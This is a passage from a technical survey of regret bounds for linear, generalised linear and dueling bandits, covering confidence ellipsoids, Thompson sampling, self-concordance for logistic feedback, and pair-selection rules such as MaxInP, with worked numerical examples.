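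**The widths shrink.** Playing φ_t multiplies det V by exactly 1 + w_t². The determinant cannot grow for ever at a fast rate: each round adds at most 1 to the sum of V's eigenvalues, so after T rounds their product is at most (λ + T/d)ᵈ. Hence

Σ_t log(1 + w_t²) ≤ d log(1 + T/(λd)).

If λ ≥ 1, every w_t² is at most 1, and x ≤ 2 log(1 + x) for such values. This gives the elliptical potential lemma:

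Σ_t w_t² ≤ 2d log(1 + T/(λd)).

For d = 10, T = 10,000 and λ = 1, the right-hand side is 138. A learner that played ten perpendicular unit vectors 1,000 times each would have squared widths of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on in each direction, which sum to 75 over all ten directions.

**Cauchy-Schwarz turns squares into a sum.** The sum of T numbers is at most √T times the square root of the sum of their squares. With probability at least 1 − δ,

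Regret(T) ≤ 2β_T √( 2dT log(1 + T/(λd)) ).

One factor of √d comes from the widths and the other from β_T, which grows like √(d log T). The product is Õ(d√T). (The theorem of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues has the same form with a slightly larger constant.)

In the running example the bound is 22,700, still above 20,000, the most a learner could lose with rewards between −1 and 1. The bound drops below this trivial limit after about 14,000 rounds. The LinUCB guarantee quoted earlier needed nearly 30 million rounds for the same problem, so most of its looseness came from the width of its confidence set.

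If the best action always beats the second best by at least Δ, the same steps give a regret bound that grows much more slowly, only with powers of log T. Every non-zero loss is then at least Δ, so it is at most its own square divided by Δ, and the regret is at most (4β_T²/Δ) Σ_t w_t². With Δ = 0.5 and 100 million rounds, this bound is 500,000, compared with 5 million for the general bound.

### How the noise level enters

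The noise level R multiplies the main part of the radius. Reducing R from 1 to 0.1 lowers the bound in the running example from 22,700 to 4,400. The bound does not fall to zero with the noise, because the ridge penalty adds the term √λ · B, which does not depend on R. Even with noiseless ratings, the bound grows like √(dT log T), although ten linearly independent plays would determine θ* exactly.

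R is also an upper bound for every round and every action, and it can be far above the typical noise. For a reward of 0 or 1, the general guarantee uses R = 0.5, but if articles get clicks 5% of the time, the standard deviation is 0.22. Bernstein-type inequalities use the variance instead of this bound, but they add a term that matters less as data accumulate. In the click example, the noise part of the radius could shrink by more than half. *Bernstein-type dimension-free concentration for self-normalised martingales* (2025) concerns inequalities of this kind for the sums that bandit proofs need.

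### What no algorithm can beat

Dani and colleagues proved that regret of order d√T is unavoidable when the action set is rich enough. A standard argument uses the 2ᵈ actions whose features are each 1/√d or −1/√d. Each weight in θ* is μ or −μ, with μ = √(d/T), and the noise is standard normal. In the best action, every feature has the same sign as its weight.

The sign of a given weight shifts each rating up or down by only μ/√d. Over T rounds, these shifts add up to exactly one standard deviation of the accumulated noise. A learner would therefore guess this sign wrong with probability at least 0.16 in every round, even if it knew all the other weights. Each wrong sign adds 2μ/√d = 2/√T to the regret per round. With d signs and T rounds, the expected regret is at least 0.32 · d√T for some choice of signs, or about 320 for d = 10 and T = 10,000.

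The θ* in this argument is short, with length d/√T, or 0.1 in the example. The signs would be easy to learn if θ* were much longer, and mistakes would lose little reward if it were much shorter. *Linear Bandits on Ellipsoids* (2025) notes that the usual lower-bound proof for the unit ball also involves only parameters very close to zero, and finds that the difficulty depends on the parameter's length. Problems with a long θ* may therefore be much easier than the d√T bound implies.

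The rate is also lower when there are few actions. Chu, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions*, prove that with K actions per round the achievable regret is of order √(dT), up to logarithms, and that no algorithm can improve on √(dT). Yu and Oh (2026), in *Practical and Optimal Algorithm for Linear Contextual Bandits with Rare Parameter Updates*, give lower bounds of √(dT log K) when K is below roughly eᵈ and d√T when K is above it. The two bounds are equal at K = eᵈ. For 20 articles with 100 features each and 10,000 visits, √(dT log K) is about 1,700 and d√T is 10,000.

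The difference comes from how many directions the intervals must cover. The ellipsoid needs a radius of about √d to cover the error in every direction at once, including the direction where the noise made it largest, and a rich action set usually contains an action close to that direction. With K actions, the learner needs only K correct intervals. The largest of K normal errors is about √(2 log K) standard errors, which is 2.4 for K = 20, while √d is 10 for d = 100.

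These narrower intervals are valid only if the noise did not influence the choice of actions. The usual way to ensure this is to divide the ratings into groups so that the choices within a group do not depend on that group's ratings. OFUL does not do this, and its guarantee stays at d√T however few actions there are.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, explores by randomising. In each round the learner draws a parameter θ̃ from a normal distribution with mean θ̂ and covariance v²V⁻¹, and plays the action that would be best if θ̃ were the true parameter. If the noise is normal with standard deviation v and the prior is a matching normal distribution, θ̃ is a draw from the Bayesian posterior, so the learner plays each action with the posterior probability that it is best. In the worked round above, with v = 1, the sampled scores are normal with means 0.5 and 0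 and standard deviations 0.32 and 1, so the learner plays (0, 1) with probability 0.32.

Randomised exploration is attractive partly because it can need less computation. Kitamura, Liu and Szepesvári (2026) point out in *Randomized Exploration for Linear Bandits via Absolute Perturbations* that after drawing θ̃, the learner only has to maximise a linear function, while OFUL adds an elliptical bonus to the function it maximises. If the actions are the 2ᵈ sign patterns in {−1, 1}ᵈ, the linear problem takes one pass over the d coordinates. The bonus couples the coordinates, so finding the best action can require searching all 2ᵈ patterns, about a million for d = 20.

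When θ* is drawn from the learner's prior, Thompson sampling's average regret over that prior is close to optimal. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling with Infinite Action Spaces* (2025) bounds this Bayesian regret by order d√(T log T). For a fixed, arbitrary θ*, the best general guarantee is Õ(d^(3/2)√T), and it applies only to a version of Thompson sampling that inflates the variance of its parameter samples.

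The extra √d comes from widening the posterior. The best action's estimated reward can be too low by as much as β times that action's width, where β is about √d. A posterior draw moves the action's score by only about one width, so in many dimensions it would almost never make up the shortfall. The proof therefore multiplies the posterior's spread by √d to make optimistic draws reasonably common. Because the draw is random in all d directions, this also increases its total distance from θ̂, measured in the norm of V, from √d to d. The loss per round is then of order d · w_t instead of √d · w_t.

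*On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* (Hamidi and Bayati, 2020) shows that the inflation is needed for more than the proof. Without it, Thompson sampling can have linear regret for a number of rounds exponential in d if its assumed prior or noise level is wrong. In the paper's example, weights come in pairs, and the learner rates each weight in a pair once, then rates the one with the higher draw again. Suppose the weights are standard normal and the ratings are noiseless, but the learner assumes noise of variance 1. Ridge regression shrinks the estimate less for the weight rated twice, so it overestimates the pair's sum by 0.054 on average.

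After n such pairs, the learner repeatedly chooses between an action worth 0 and an action A with features −1/√n on all the weights. The bias lowers A's estimated value by 0.054√n, while the spread of the draws stays near 0.9. For n = 10,000, the bias is 5.4, so even when A is the better action, the learner typically picks it less than once in a million rounds, and it learns nothing from the other action. For n = 100, the bias is only 0.54 and the learner tries A often. In this construction, the exponential failure therefore occurs only with thousands of features. Better data do not prevent it, because the ratings are already noiseless.

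Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling*, describe variance inflation as raising the likelihood to a power α below 1, which multiplies the posterior variance by about 1/α. With α = 1/d, they recover the d^(3/2)√T upper bound. They also prove that this version incurs regret of order d^(3/2)√T on a cube of actions, because the inflated draws repeatedly get a constant fraction of the signs wrong. Their lower bound contains the factor Φ(−c√(αd)), where c is a constant. This factor does not shrink as d grows when α = 1/d, but it shrinks exponentially without inflation, so the result does not show that ordinary Thompson sampling has the same regret on the cube.

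On some action sets, Thompson sampling does not need an inflated posterior. *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)* (2025) proves a regret bound of Õ(d√T) for the ordinary algorithm under structural conditions satisfied by, for example, the unit ball. Feel-Good Thompson sampling, a variant that tilts the posterior towards optimistic parameters, matches the lower bound, but Kitamura and colleagues object that sampling from the tilted distribution takes much more computation.

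Kitamura and colleagues' proposal keeps the normal draw but replaces the random part of each score with its absolute value. For any given action, this bonus, suitably scaled, equals OFUL's on average. The learner solves two linear problems per round, one for each sign of the perturbation, and the regret proof follows the three steps above almost unchanged. The guarantee is still d^(3/2)√T, because the learner picks the action after seeing the draw and so tends to favour one with an unusually large bonus. Taking the maximum over many draws brings the rule closer to OFUL, but Kitamura and colleagues have no regret bound for any finite number of draws.

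### Learning with few updates

OFUL recomputes its estimate after every rating, which is impractical if each update means retraining and checking a deployed system. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues give a version that updates only when det V has grown by a factor of 1 + C since the last update. With C = 1, it updates at most d log₂(1 + T/(λd)) times, or about 100 times in 10,000 rounds when d = 10 and λ = 1. The main term of the regret bound rises by a factor of only √2. In a two-dimensional simulation, a version of this kind had similar regret to the original and used about 350 times less computation.

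Yu and Oh reduce the number of updates to order log log T, at times fixed in advance. A simple calculation shows why so few can be enough. Suppose, ignoring d, that a learner that updates after n rounds loses about 1/√n per round until its next update. If the first interval ends at round T^(1/2) and the second at T^(3/4), the total loss in the second is at most T^(3/4)/T^(1/4) = √T. Ending the later intervals at T^(7/8), T^(15/16) and so on keeps the loss in each at about √T. For a million rounds, the first three intervals end near rounds 1,000, 32,000 and 178,000, and six cover the whole run.

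Earlier algorithms with this many updates planned their exploration for a whole interval in advance, which took heavy computation. Yu and Oh observe that the widths ‖φ‖_(V⁻¹) depend on the features of the chosen actions and not on the ratings. The learner can therefore keep V current between updates and explore the actions it is least sure of. When the ratings arrive, it eliminates any action that is clearly worse than another. The regret matches the lower bounds for both few and many actions, up to logarithmic factors. The basic analysis assumes that the action sets in different rounds are drawn independently from the same distribution, whereas OFUL allows any sequence of action sets. Yu and Oh partly relax this assumption for the faster of their two algorithms.

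## Online learning when a curved link shapes the feedback

If the feedback is a click or a thumbs-up, the learner can still explore by optimism, as it does with numeric ratings. But the slope of the link affects both how much the learner can infer from a label and how much regret a mistake adds. The first regret bounds, from 2010, grew in proportion to κ, which suggested that curved links could greatly increase regret. Ten years later, theorists proved that a link that is flat around the best actions lowers regret over a long run.

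### Two measures of curvature

The worst-case constant κ is one divided by the smallest slope of the logistic function over the range of possible scores. For scores between −B and B, κ is about 150 when B = 5 and 22,000 when B = 10. Values this large occur in ordinary applications. *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* points out that κ is about 1,000 when visitors click with probability 0.001.

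The constant κ* uses only the slopes at the best actions. With φ*ₜ for the features of the best action in round t,

κ* = 1 / [ (1/T) Σₜ μ′(⟨θ*, φ*ₜ⟩) ].

The constant κ* never exceeds κ. For the logistic link, κ* is 4 if the best action always has a score of 0, and 150 if it always has a score of 5. If the score is 0 in half of the rounds and 5 in the other half, the average slope is 0.128 and κ* is 7.8. The rounds with a score of 0, where the link is steep, contribute most of that average.

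Papers use these symbols in conflicting ways. In *Provably Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits*, κ is the smallest slope itself, so the exploration bonus is divided by κ. Sarmasarkar (2026), in *Shuffle and Joint Differential Privacy for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits*, writes κ* for one divided by the largest slope of any available action. This κ* may be as small as 4 even when the best actions are saturated. Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes (2020), in *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, add a third constant, κ_X, which is defined like κ but only at the true parameter. If the learner knows only that B is at most 10, but the true scores never go beyond 5, then κ is 22,000 and κ_X is 150.

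### How the 2010 algorithm picks up a factor of κ

The algorithm of Filippi and colleagues, GLM-UCB, fits θ̂ by maximum likelihood and plays the action with the highest value of

μ(⟨θ̂, φ⟩) + (bonus factor) · ‖φ‖_(V⁻¹),

a rule that *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (2021) sets out in pseudocode. V is the same matrix as in the linear case.

The factor κ comes from the size of the bonus. Ignoring the ridge penalty, the gradient of the likelihood is zero at θ̂, which means that

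Σₛ [ μ(⟨θ̂, φₛ⟩) − μ(⟨θ*, φₛ⟩) ] φₛ = Σₛ εₛφₛ.

Each difference in brackets equals aₛ⟨θ̂ − θ*, φₛ⟩, where aₛ is the average slope of the link between the two scores. The error θ̂ − θ* is therefore G⁻¹ Σₛ εₛφₛ, with G = Σₛ aₛφₛφₛᵀ. The 2010 analysis replaces every aₛ with the smallest slope, 1/κ. This gives

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_V ≤ κ ‖Σₛ εₛφₛ‖_(V⁻¹),

so the confidence ellipsoid is κ times as wide as it would be for a linear link with the same noise. *Linear Thompson Sampling Revisited* (2016) takes over this bound and obtains the same factor for Thompson sampling.

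The analysis then multiplies by the largest slope, which is 1/4 for the logistic link, to turn an error in the score into an error in expected feedback. Together the two steps multiply the regret bound by κ/4, which is 38 for B = 5 and 5,500 for B = 10. But no single action can have both slopes, because the largest occurs at a score of 0 and the smallest at B or −B.

The resulting regret bound is of order κd√T, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants, with d = 10, the bound drops below the trivial limit of T only after about 2 million rounds if κ = 150, and after about 48 billion if κ = 22,000.

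### Self-concordance

A better analysis has to compare the slopes at two nearby scores without falling back on the extremes. Self-concordance makes this possible. It requires that

|μ″(z)| ≤ R μ′(z) for every score z,

so the slope cannot change faster than R times its own size. The constant R is 1 for the logistic and Poisson models and 0 for the Gaussian. When rewards lie between 0 and R and follow the canonical exponential family with g = 1, the property is automatic: μ′ is the variance of the reward and μ″ its third central moment, and no reward can be further than R from its mean.

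Dividing by μ′ shows that the logarithm of the slope changes at a rate of at most R. As *Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent* (2026) derives by integrating this rate,

e^(−R|z − z′|) μ′(z) ≤ μ′(z′) ≤ e^(R|z − z′|) μ′(z).

For example, the logistic slope is 0.0066 at a score of 5 and 0.0177 at a score of 4, a ratio of 2.66, which is just within the limit of e ≈ 2.72. The probit link does not satisfy the condition everywhere on the line, because its slope shrinks faster than any exponential far from zero.

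The average slope aₛ between two scores is then at least μ′(⟨θ*, φₛ⟩)/(1 + RD), where D is the distance between them. In the logistic model, if the learner restricts θ̂ to length B, D is at most 2B. Now let

H = λI + Σₛ μ′(⟨θ*, φₛ⟩) φₛφₛᵀ,

which is the Fisher information plus the ridge penalty. Up to the bias from that penalty,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_H ≤ (1 + 2B) ‖Σₛ εₛφₛ‖_(H⁻¹).

The factor in front is 11 for B = 5 and 21 for B = 10, compared with 150 and 22,000 in the old argument. The local slopes now determine the shape of the ellipsoid.

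This step leaves the noise term on the right-hand side. The self-normalised bound for linear bandits assumes the same noise level in every round, so it treats the nearly certain labels of a saturated action as if they were as noisy as any others. Metelli, Drago and Mussi (2025) explain in *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* that this assumption brings back the dependence on the smallest slope. *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, by Faury and colleagues, proves a Bernstein-type inequality that uses each label's own variance. With λ = d log T, this inequality bounds the noise term by order √(d log T), with no factor of κ.

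### From κd√T to d√(T/κ*)

Filippi and colleagues conjectured that a factor of √κ could be removed from the regret bound. Faury and colleagues prove this with their first algorithm, whose regret is of order d√(κT). Their second algorithm has regret of order d√T + κd², so κ no longer multiplies √T.

The argument is easiest to see for an optimistic learner. Let zₜ be the true score of the action played in round t, and z̃ₜ its score under the optimistic parameter. The loss is at most μ(z̃ₜ) − μ(zₜ), which is at most

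μ′(zₜ)(z̃ₜ − zₜ) + (a constant) · (z̃ₜ − zₜ)².

If β is the radius of the ellipsoid, the gap z̃ₜ − zₜ is at most 2β‖φₜ‖_(H⁻¹). In the first term, split the slope into two square roots and attach one of them to the features. H grows in each round by exactly the outer product of √μ′(zₜ) φₜ with itself, so the elliptical potential lemma applies to these rescaled features. With β of order √d, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then bounds the sum of the first terms by order

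d √( Σₜ μ′(zₜ) ).

No slope exceeds 1/4, so this is at most of order d√T. The proof still compares H with V/κ for the squared terms, whose sum is of order κd².

Abeille and colleagues improve the first part by noting that a good learner mostly plays actions close to the best one, where the slope averages 1/κ*. Self-concordance makes this precise. With R = 1, the slopes at two scores differ by at most the difference in expected feedback, so

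Σₜ μ′(zₜ) ≤ T/κ* + Regret(T).

Substituting this into the bound gives an inequality with the regret on both sides, and solving for the regret gives a bound of order d√(T/κ*) + κd². The table lists the value of each bound for d = 10, a million rounds and κ = κ* = 150, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Result | Order of regret | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Filippi and colleagues, 2010 | κd√T | 1,500,000 |
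| Faury and colleagues, first algorithm, 2020 | d√(κT) | 122,000 |
| Faury and colleagues, second algorithm, 2020 | d√T + κd² | 25,000 |
| Abeille and colleagues, 2020 | d√(T/κ*) + κd² | 16,000 |

The second algorithm of Faury and colleagues is impractical because it needs non-convex optimisation and a list of constraints that grows with every round. OFULog, by Abeille and colleagues, drops the constraints but keeps a non-convex confidence set. Abeille and colleagues therefore also give a relaxed version, whose confidence set contains every θ with a negative log-likelihood close to the minimum. This set is convex, so with a finite list of actions the learner solves one convex problem per action.

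In 2024 Lee, Yun and Jun extended the rate d√(T/κ*) to self-concordant generalised linear models in *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models*. Zhang and colleagues note that Lee, Yun and Jun's leading term contains no factor of B or R, so the factor 1 + 2B is also gone. Metelli and colleagues extend the rate to kernel methods, where the feature vector may be infinitely long and a measure of information gain replaces d.

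Self-concordance seems to be more than a convenience. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) compares its method with an earlier one that assumes only that the noise has finite variance. The earlier method's confidence set ignores the local slope, and κ stays in its leading term.

### Why a flat link helps, and when it does not

Suppose the learner has n labels for an action near the best one. Each label carries information 1/κ* about the score, so the standard error of the score is √(κ*/n). An error in the score changes the expected feedback by about 1/κ* times that error, so the standard error of the expected feedback is 1/√(κ*n). With 10,000 labels and κ* = 4, the two standard errors are 0.02 and 0.005. With κ* = 150, they are 0.12 and 0.0008. The greater saturation at κ* = 150 makes the standard error of the score about six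 times larger, but an error of a given size in the score changes the expected feedback by only about 1/38 as much.

Abeille and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in general. Their lower bound applies when the available actions are exactly the vectors of length 1. For any θ*, once T is at least d²κ*, every learner has regret of at least order d√(T/κ*) either on θ* or on some parameter very close to it. A rough version of the argument, ignoring constants and the length of θ*, goes as follows.

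1. The best action points along θ*. A learner with low regret on θ* stays close to this action, so it gathers little information about the d − 1 perpendicular directions. If its regret is d√(T/κ*), the information about each of them is about √(T/κ*).
2. The learner therefore cannot detect a shift of θ* whose square is below √(κ*/T) in each perpendicular direction. Together, such shifts have a squared length of about d√(κ*/T).
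3. If the true parameter is the shifted one, a learner that keeps playing the old best action loses about 1/κ* times this squared length in every round. Over T rounds that comes to d√(T/κ*).

The factor 1/κ* in the last step converts a loss in score into a loss in expected feedback. If regret is instead defined as the sum of the score gaps, the factor disappears and the same argument gives d√(κ*T). The table compares the two measures for d = 10 and a million rounds.

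| Score of the best action | κ* | Regret in feedback | Regret in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 3,200 | 31,000 |
| 5 | 150 | 820 | 120,000 |

The right measure depends on what the label stands for. A news site that wants clicks should count clicks. If a thumbs-up is only a sign of how useful an answer was, and the score is that usefulness, the second measure is the relevant one. For example, two answers with scores of 4 and 5 get a thumbs-up 98.2% and 99.3% of the time, so they are almost equally good when measured by feedback, but they differ in usefulness as much as answers with scores of 0 and 1.

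Even when clicks are the goal, a small regret may be a large share of the clicks available. If the best article gets clicks 0.1% of the time, κ* is about 1,000. For d = 10 and a million visits, the bound is then about 320 clicks, while always showing the best article would bring only 1,000. The bound is smaller than the total number of available clicks only after 100,000 visits.

### Where κ remains

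In the worst case, the lower-order term κd² is large. With κ = κ* = 150 and d = 10, it is 15,000, and the leading term d√(T/κ*) exceeds it only after about 340 million rounds.

The lower-order term reflects a difficulty in the early rounds. If the best action has a score of 5, playing one with a score of −5 loses 0.99, and the label is "no" 99.3% of the time, so it reveals little about θ*. Abeille and colleagues call such actions detrimental. When the best score is positive, every action with a score of −1 or less is detrimental. They prove that the lower-order term is at most of order d² plus the number of times the learner plays a detrimental action, and also at most κ_X d².

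How often that happens depends on the action set. If only K actions are detrimental, the lower-order term is at most of order d² + dK, whatever κ is. If the actions fill the unit ball, the term is at most of order d³ according to one of the paper's propositions, and d² according to its theorem for that case. OFULog adapts to these cases automatically because it searches for an optimistic parameter. An algorithm that adds a bonus to each action's estimate would need a different bonus for each kind of action set.

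Some action sets are hard for every algorithm. Dong, Ma and Van Roy (2019) constructed problems in which κ is very large compared with T and no policy has regret that grows more slowly than T. A learner can take a long time to find a good action if nearly all actions look equally bad and a failure on one reveals almost nothing about the others.

### Learning in one pass

Maximum likelihood uses all past labels at every refit, so the time and memory per round grow with t. GLB-OMD, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, processes each label once and then discards it. It uses online mirror descent, which lowers the latest loss while keeping the new estimate close to the current one.

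Let ℓₜ be the negative log-likelihood of the label in round t. The algorithm starts from any θ₁ of length at most B and from H₁ = λI, and repeats four steps:

1. Play the action with the highest ⟨θₜ, φ⟩ + βₜ‖φ‖_(Hₜ⁻¹) and observe the label.
2. Replace ℓₜ with a quadratic surrogate that has the same gradient and Hessian at θₜ:

   ℓ̃ₜ(θ) = ⟨∇ℓₜ(θₜ), θ − θₜ⟩ + ½‖θ − θₜ‖²_(∇²ℓₜ(θₜ)).

3. Let θₜ₊₁ be the parameter of length at most B that minimises ℓ̃ₜ(θ) + ‖θ − θₜ‖²_(Hₜ)/(2η), where η = 1 + RB.
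4. Add μ′(⟨θₜ₊₁, φₜ⟩)φₜφₜᵀ/g to Hₜ. This local matrix records the slope at the new estimate and never revises it.

For d = 10, the learner stores ten weights and a 10 × 10 matrix, no matter how long it runs. Each update takes time of order d³, and choosing an action takes time of order d² per available action.

Theorem 1 of Zhang and colleagues states that with probability at least 1 − δ, θ* lies within βₜ of θₜ in the norm of Hₜ in every round, where

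βₜ² = 4λB² + 2η log(1/δ) + 6dη² log(2 + 2Lt/(λg)).

L is the largest slope of the link. The radius does not contain κ, but its constants are large. The theorem sets λ to 2 · max{7dηR², max(3ηRB, 1)L/g}, which is 840 for a logistic link with d = 10 and B = 5. With δ = 0.05, β is about 300 after 10,000 rounds. Even if every label were for the same action and had the largest possible slope, the interval for that action's score would need about 350,000 labels to shrink to ±1.

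The difficulty in the proof is that θₛ₊₁ already depends on the label in round s, so the usual inequalities for noise do not apply to ℓₛ(θₛ₊₁). Zhang and colleagues bound the squared error by three quantities: a starting error, 2η times the sum of ℓₛ(θ*) − ℓₛ(θₛ₊₁), and minus two thirds of the sum of the squared steps ‖θₛ₊₁ − θₛ‖²_(Hₛ). They then insert an intermediate loss,

mₛ = −log E[ exp(−ℓₛ(θ)) ],

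where θ is a draw from a normal distribution centred on θₛ. This distribution depends only on earlier labels. The exponential of Σₛ[ℓₛ(θ*) − mₛ] is a ratio of likelihoods with mean 1, so by Markov's inequality the sum exceeds log(1/δ) with probability at most δ. The remaining gap between mₛ and ℓₛ(θₛ₊₁) adds two thirds of the sum of the squared steps, which cancels the negative term, and a multiple of dη² log t.

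The regret is of order d√(T/κ*) in d, T and κ*, with a lower-order term proportional to κd². The price of the single pass is a factor of about B√(B² + log T) in the leading term for the logistic link, which Lee and colleagues avoid. The comparison by Zhang and colleagues shows only the dependence on T and on the curvature constants:

| Method | Leading regret | Time per round | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
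| GLM-UCB (2010) | κ(log T)^(3/2)√T | t | t |
| GLOC (2017) | κ log T √T | constant | constant |
| OFUGLB (Lee and colleagues, 2024) | log T √(T/κ*) | t | t |
| RS-GLinCB (2024) | log T √(T/κ*) | (log t)² on average | t |
| GLB-OMD (2025) | log T √(T/κ*) | constant | constant |

Two earlier methods nearly matched this result, but only for the logistic link. The 2022 method takes O(log t) time per round and needs a warm-up. The 2023 method takes constant time per round, but its regret has an extra factor of √log T.

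In simulations with logistic feedback, Zhang and colleagues drew θ* with length 3, 5 or 7, which made κ 21, 137 or 963, and averaged the results over ten runs. OFUGLB had the lowest regret and the longest running time. GLOC was the fastest but had relatively large regret. GLB-OMD had slightly more regret than OFUGLB but was far faster. Its running time did not depend on κ, whereas RS-GLinCB's rose with κ because it updated more often. With Poisson feedback, GLB-OMD needed a thousandth of OFUGLB's computation and had modestly higher regret.

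The leading regret term can also stay free of κ under other practical limits. Yu and Oh extend their rarely updating algorithm to generalised linear models, again with order log log T updates. Sarmasarkar gives an algorithm that keeps each user's context and reward private when making recommendations to others. Its regret has the usual term of order d√T and a privacy term that also grows like √T, so the extra regret from privacy does not become negligible as T grows.

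### Few actions: trading d against κ

With K actions per round, linear bandit algorithms can achieve regret of order √(dT) instead of d√T by using narrower confidence intervals. Earlier algorithms for logistic feedback matched this rate under a context-diversity assumption, which requires the features to vary by at least σ₀² in every direction on average. Since features have length at most 1, σ₀² cannot exceed 1/d. The regret bounds contain a term dσ₀⁻⁸, which is therefore at least d⁵, or 100,000 for d = 10. If the features lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, σ₀ is zero and the guarantees fail.

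Bae and Lee (2026), in *Logistic Bandits with Õ(√dT) Regret without Context Diversity Assumptions*, remove the assumption. They require only that the contexts do not depend on the learner's earlier actions and rewards. Their regret bound is of order

κ√(dT) + κ^2.5 d^2.5.

The narrow intervals need weights that are independent of the noise. Grouping the ratings ensures this in the linear case but not with a logistic link, because the slopes in the error formula depend on θ̂, which depends on every label in the group. Bae and Lee split each group into a pilot set, which gives a first estimate θ̄, and an estimation set, which corrects θ̄ with a single Newton step. The matrix in that step uses the slopes at θ̄. Since θ̄ does not depend on the noise in the estimation set, a standard inequality for sums of independent variables applies. A new label goes to the pilot set if its direction is still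 uncertain there, and otherwise to the estimation set.

The result improves the dependence on d by a factor of √d but puts κ back into the leading term. The new leading term is smaller than d√(T/κ*) only if d exceeds κ²κ*. For B = 1 and a best score of 1, both constants are about 5, so the threshold is about 130 features. For κ = κ* = 150, the threshold is more than 3 million.

The lower-order term in Bae and Lee's bound delays the benefit further. With 1,000 features and both constants near 5, the leading terms are 160√T for Bae and Lee and 440√T for the older bound. But Bae and Lee's lower-order term, κ^2.5 d^2.5, is about 1.8 billion, while the older bound's, κd², is about 5 million, so Bae and Lee's total is smaller only after about 40 trillion rounds. Under the diversity assumption, an algorithm from 2021 already has a leading term of √(dT), without κ. It is an open question whether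 an algorithm can achieve this with arbitrary contexts.

A refined version of the bound replaces d with a measure of how many directions the observed features span, which can be far smaller. Consistent with this, the method had lower regret in experiments than three earlier algorithms for K actions when the features were concentrated in few directions, but an earlier algorithm based on Thompson sampling was competitive when they spanned the whole space.

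### More than two outcomes

A multinomial logistic bandit can model feedback with several possible outcomes, such as a shopper buying an item, adding it to the cart or leaving. Each of the M outcomes has its own weight vector, and an outcome's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. A known vector ρ lists the value of each outcome. In *Enjoying Non-Linearity in Multinomial Logistic Bandits*, Boudart, Gaillard and Rudi (2026) define κ* for this model as ‖ρ‖² divided by the variance of the reward at the best action. For a click worth 1, this reduces to the earlier definition.

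For a finite set of actions, they prove regret of order ‖ρ‖d√(MT/κ*) and a matching lower bound, with computation per round that does not grow with t. The best earlier efficient method had regret of order ‖ρ‖dM√T. If the three outcomes are worth 1, 0.3 and 0, and the best action leads to them with probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, then κ* is about 75 and the new leading term is 15 times smaller. As with clicks, a lower-order term still contains κ. The algorithm first explores until the plausible parameters are close enough together for self-concordance to introduce only a constant factor, and then runs a form of online mirror descent among them.

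### Thompson sampling

Perneczky, Abeille and Janz (2026), in *Variance-sensitive Thompson sampling for generalised linear bandits, revisited*, prove a bound for Thompson sampling of order d^(3/2)√(T/κ*), plus a term for the warm-up. The extra factor of √d also appears in the linear case. Their proof limits how much the value of the sampled best action varies from draw to draw. They also report flaws in the proofs of two earlier papers, from 2022 and 2024, which had claimed bounds that shrink with the link's slope at the best action.

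During the warm-up, the learner repeatedly plays the action with the widest interval until it knows all the scores closely enough for the slopes to be comparable. With d = 10, κ = 150 and a horizon of one million rounds, a learner whose actions fill the unit ball would need about 77 million rounds to meet the theorem's condition, even with a confidence radius of only √10. Earlier data could replace some or all of the warm-up.

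Perneczky and colleagues can remove the warm-up by recomputing every past slope at the latest estimate, but the learner must then keep all its data. Zhang and colleagues' one-pass ellipsoids appear too weak for this proof. It remains open whether Thompson sampling can have the same guarantee with neither a warm-up nor stored data.

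## Online learning from comparisons between two actions

When feedback comes from comparisons, an online learner must choose two actions in every round. In a contextual dueling bandit, the learner observes a context x, plays actions a and b, and receives one bit that records which one won. An example is a chatbot that shows its user two answers and asks which is better. Most of the theory assumes that the outcomes of these comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry-Luce model.

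The user sees both answers, so regret usually counts the shortfall of both. If r is the score and a* the best action in the context of round t, that round adds

Rₜ = 2r(xₜ, a*) − r(xₜ, aₜ) − r(xₜ, bₜ).

Saha (2021), in *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits*, uses half this sum, the average shortfall of the two actions. Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models*, also consider weak regret, which counts only the better action of the pair and so suits a user who ignores the worse one. For features of length at most 1, they prove that weak regret of order √(dT) is unavoidable in the worst case, the same lower bound that Saha proves for the average shortfall.

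### Why an ordinary logistic bandit fails

The label has the same form as a click on an item with features φ(x, a) − φ(x, b), so a learner can treat each pair as a single action and use the estimation step of a logistic bandit algorithm. The algorithm's rule for choosing actions is unsuitable, because it maximises clicks and would therefore favour the pair in which the first action is most likely to win. Suppose three answers have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The best answer beats the worst 88% of the time and beats itself 50% of the time, so, as Saha points out, the algorithm converges to the best answer paired with the worst. It then loses 2 in every round, or 20,000 over 10,000 rounds.

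Comparing the best action with itself is the only choice that incurs no regret. But the feature difference is then zero, so both labels are equally likely and the result gives no information about θ*. The learner therefore needs pairs of good actions whose features differ in directions where its estimate of θ* is still uncertain.

### Rules for choosing the pair

Let V be the sum of the outer products of past feature differences, and let w(a, b) = ‖φ(x, a) − φ(x, b)‖_(V⁻¹) be the width of a pair. Saha's simpler algorithm, Maximum-Informative-Pair (MaxInP), starts with some random pairs and then repeats three steps:

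1. Fit θ̂ to all past comparisons by maximum likelihood.
2. Keep every action that no rival clearly beats. Action a survives if ⟨θ̂, φ(x, a) − φ(x, b)⟩ + η·w(a, b) is positive for every other action b.
3. Play the two survivors with the largest width.

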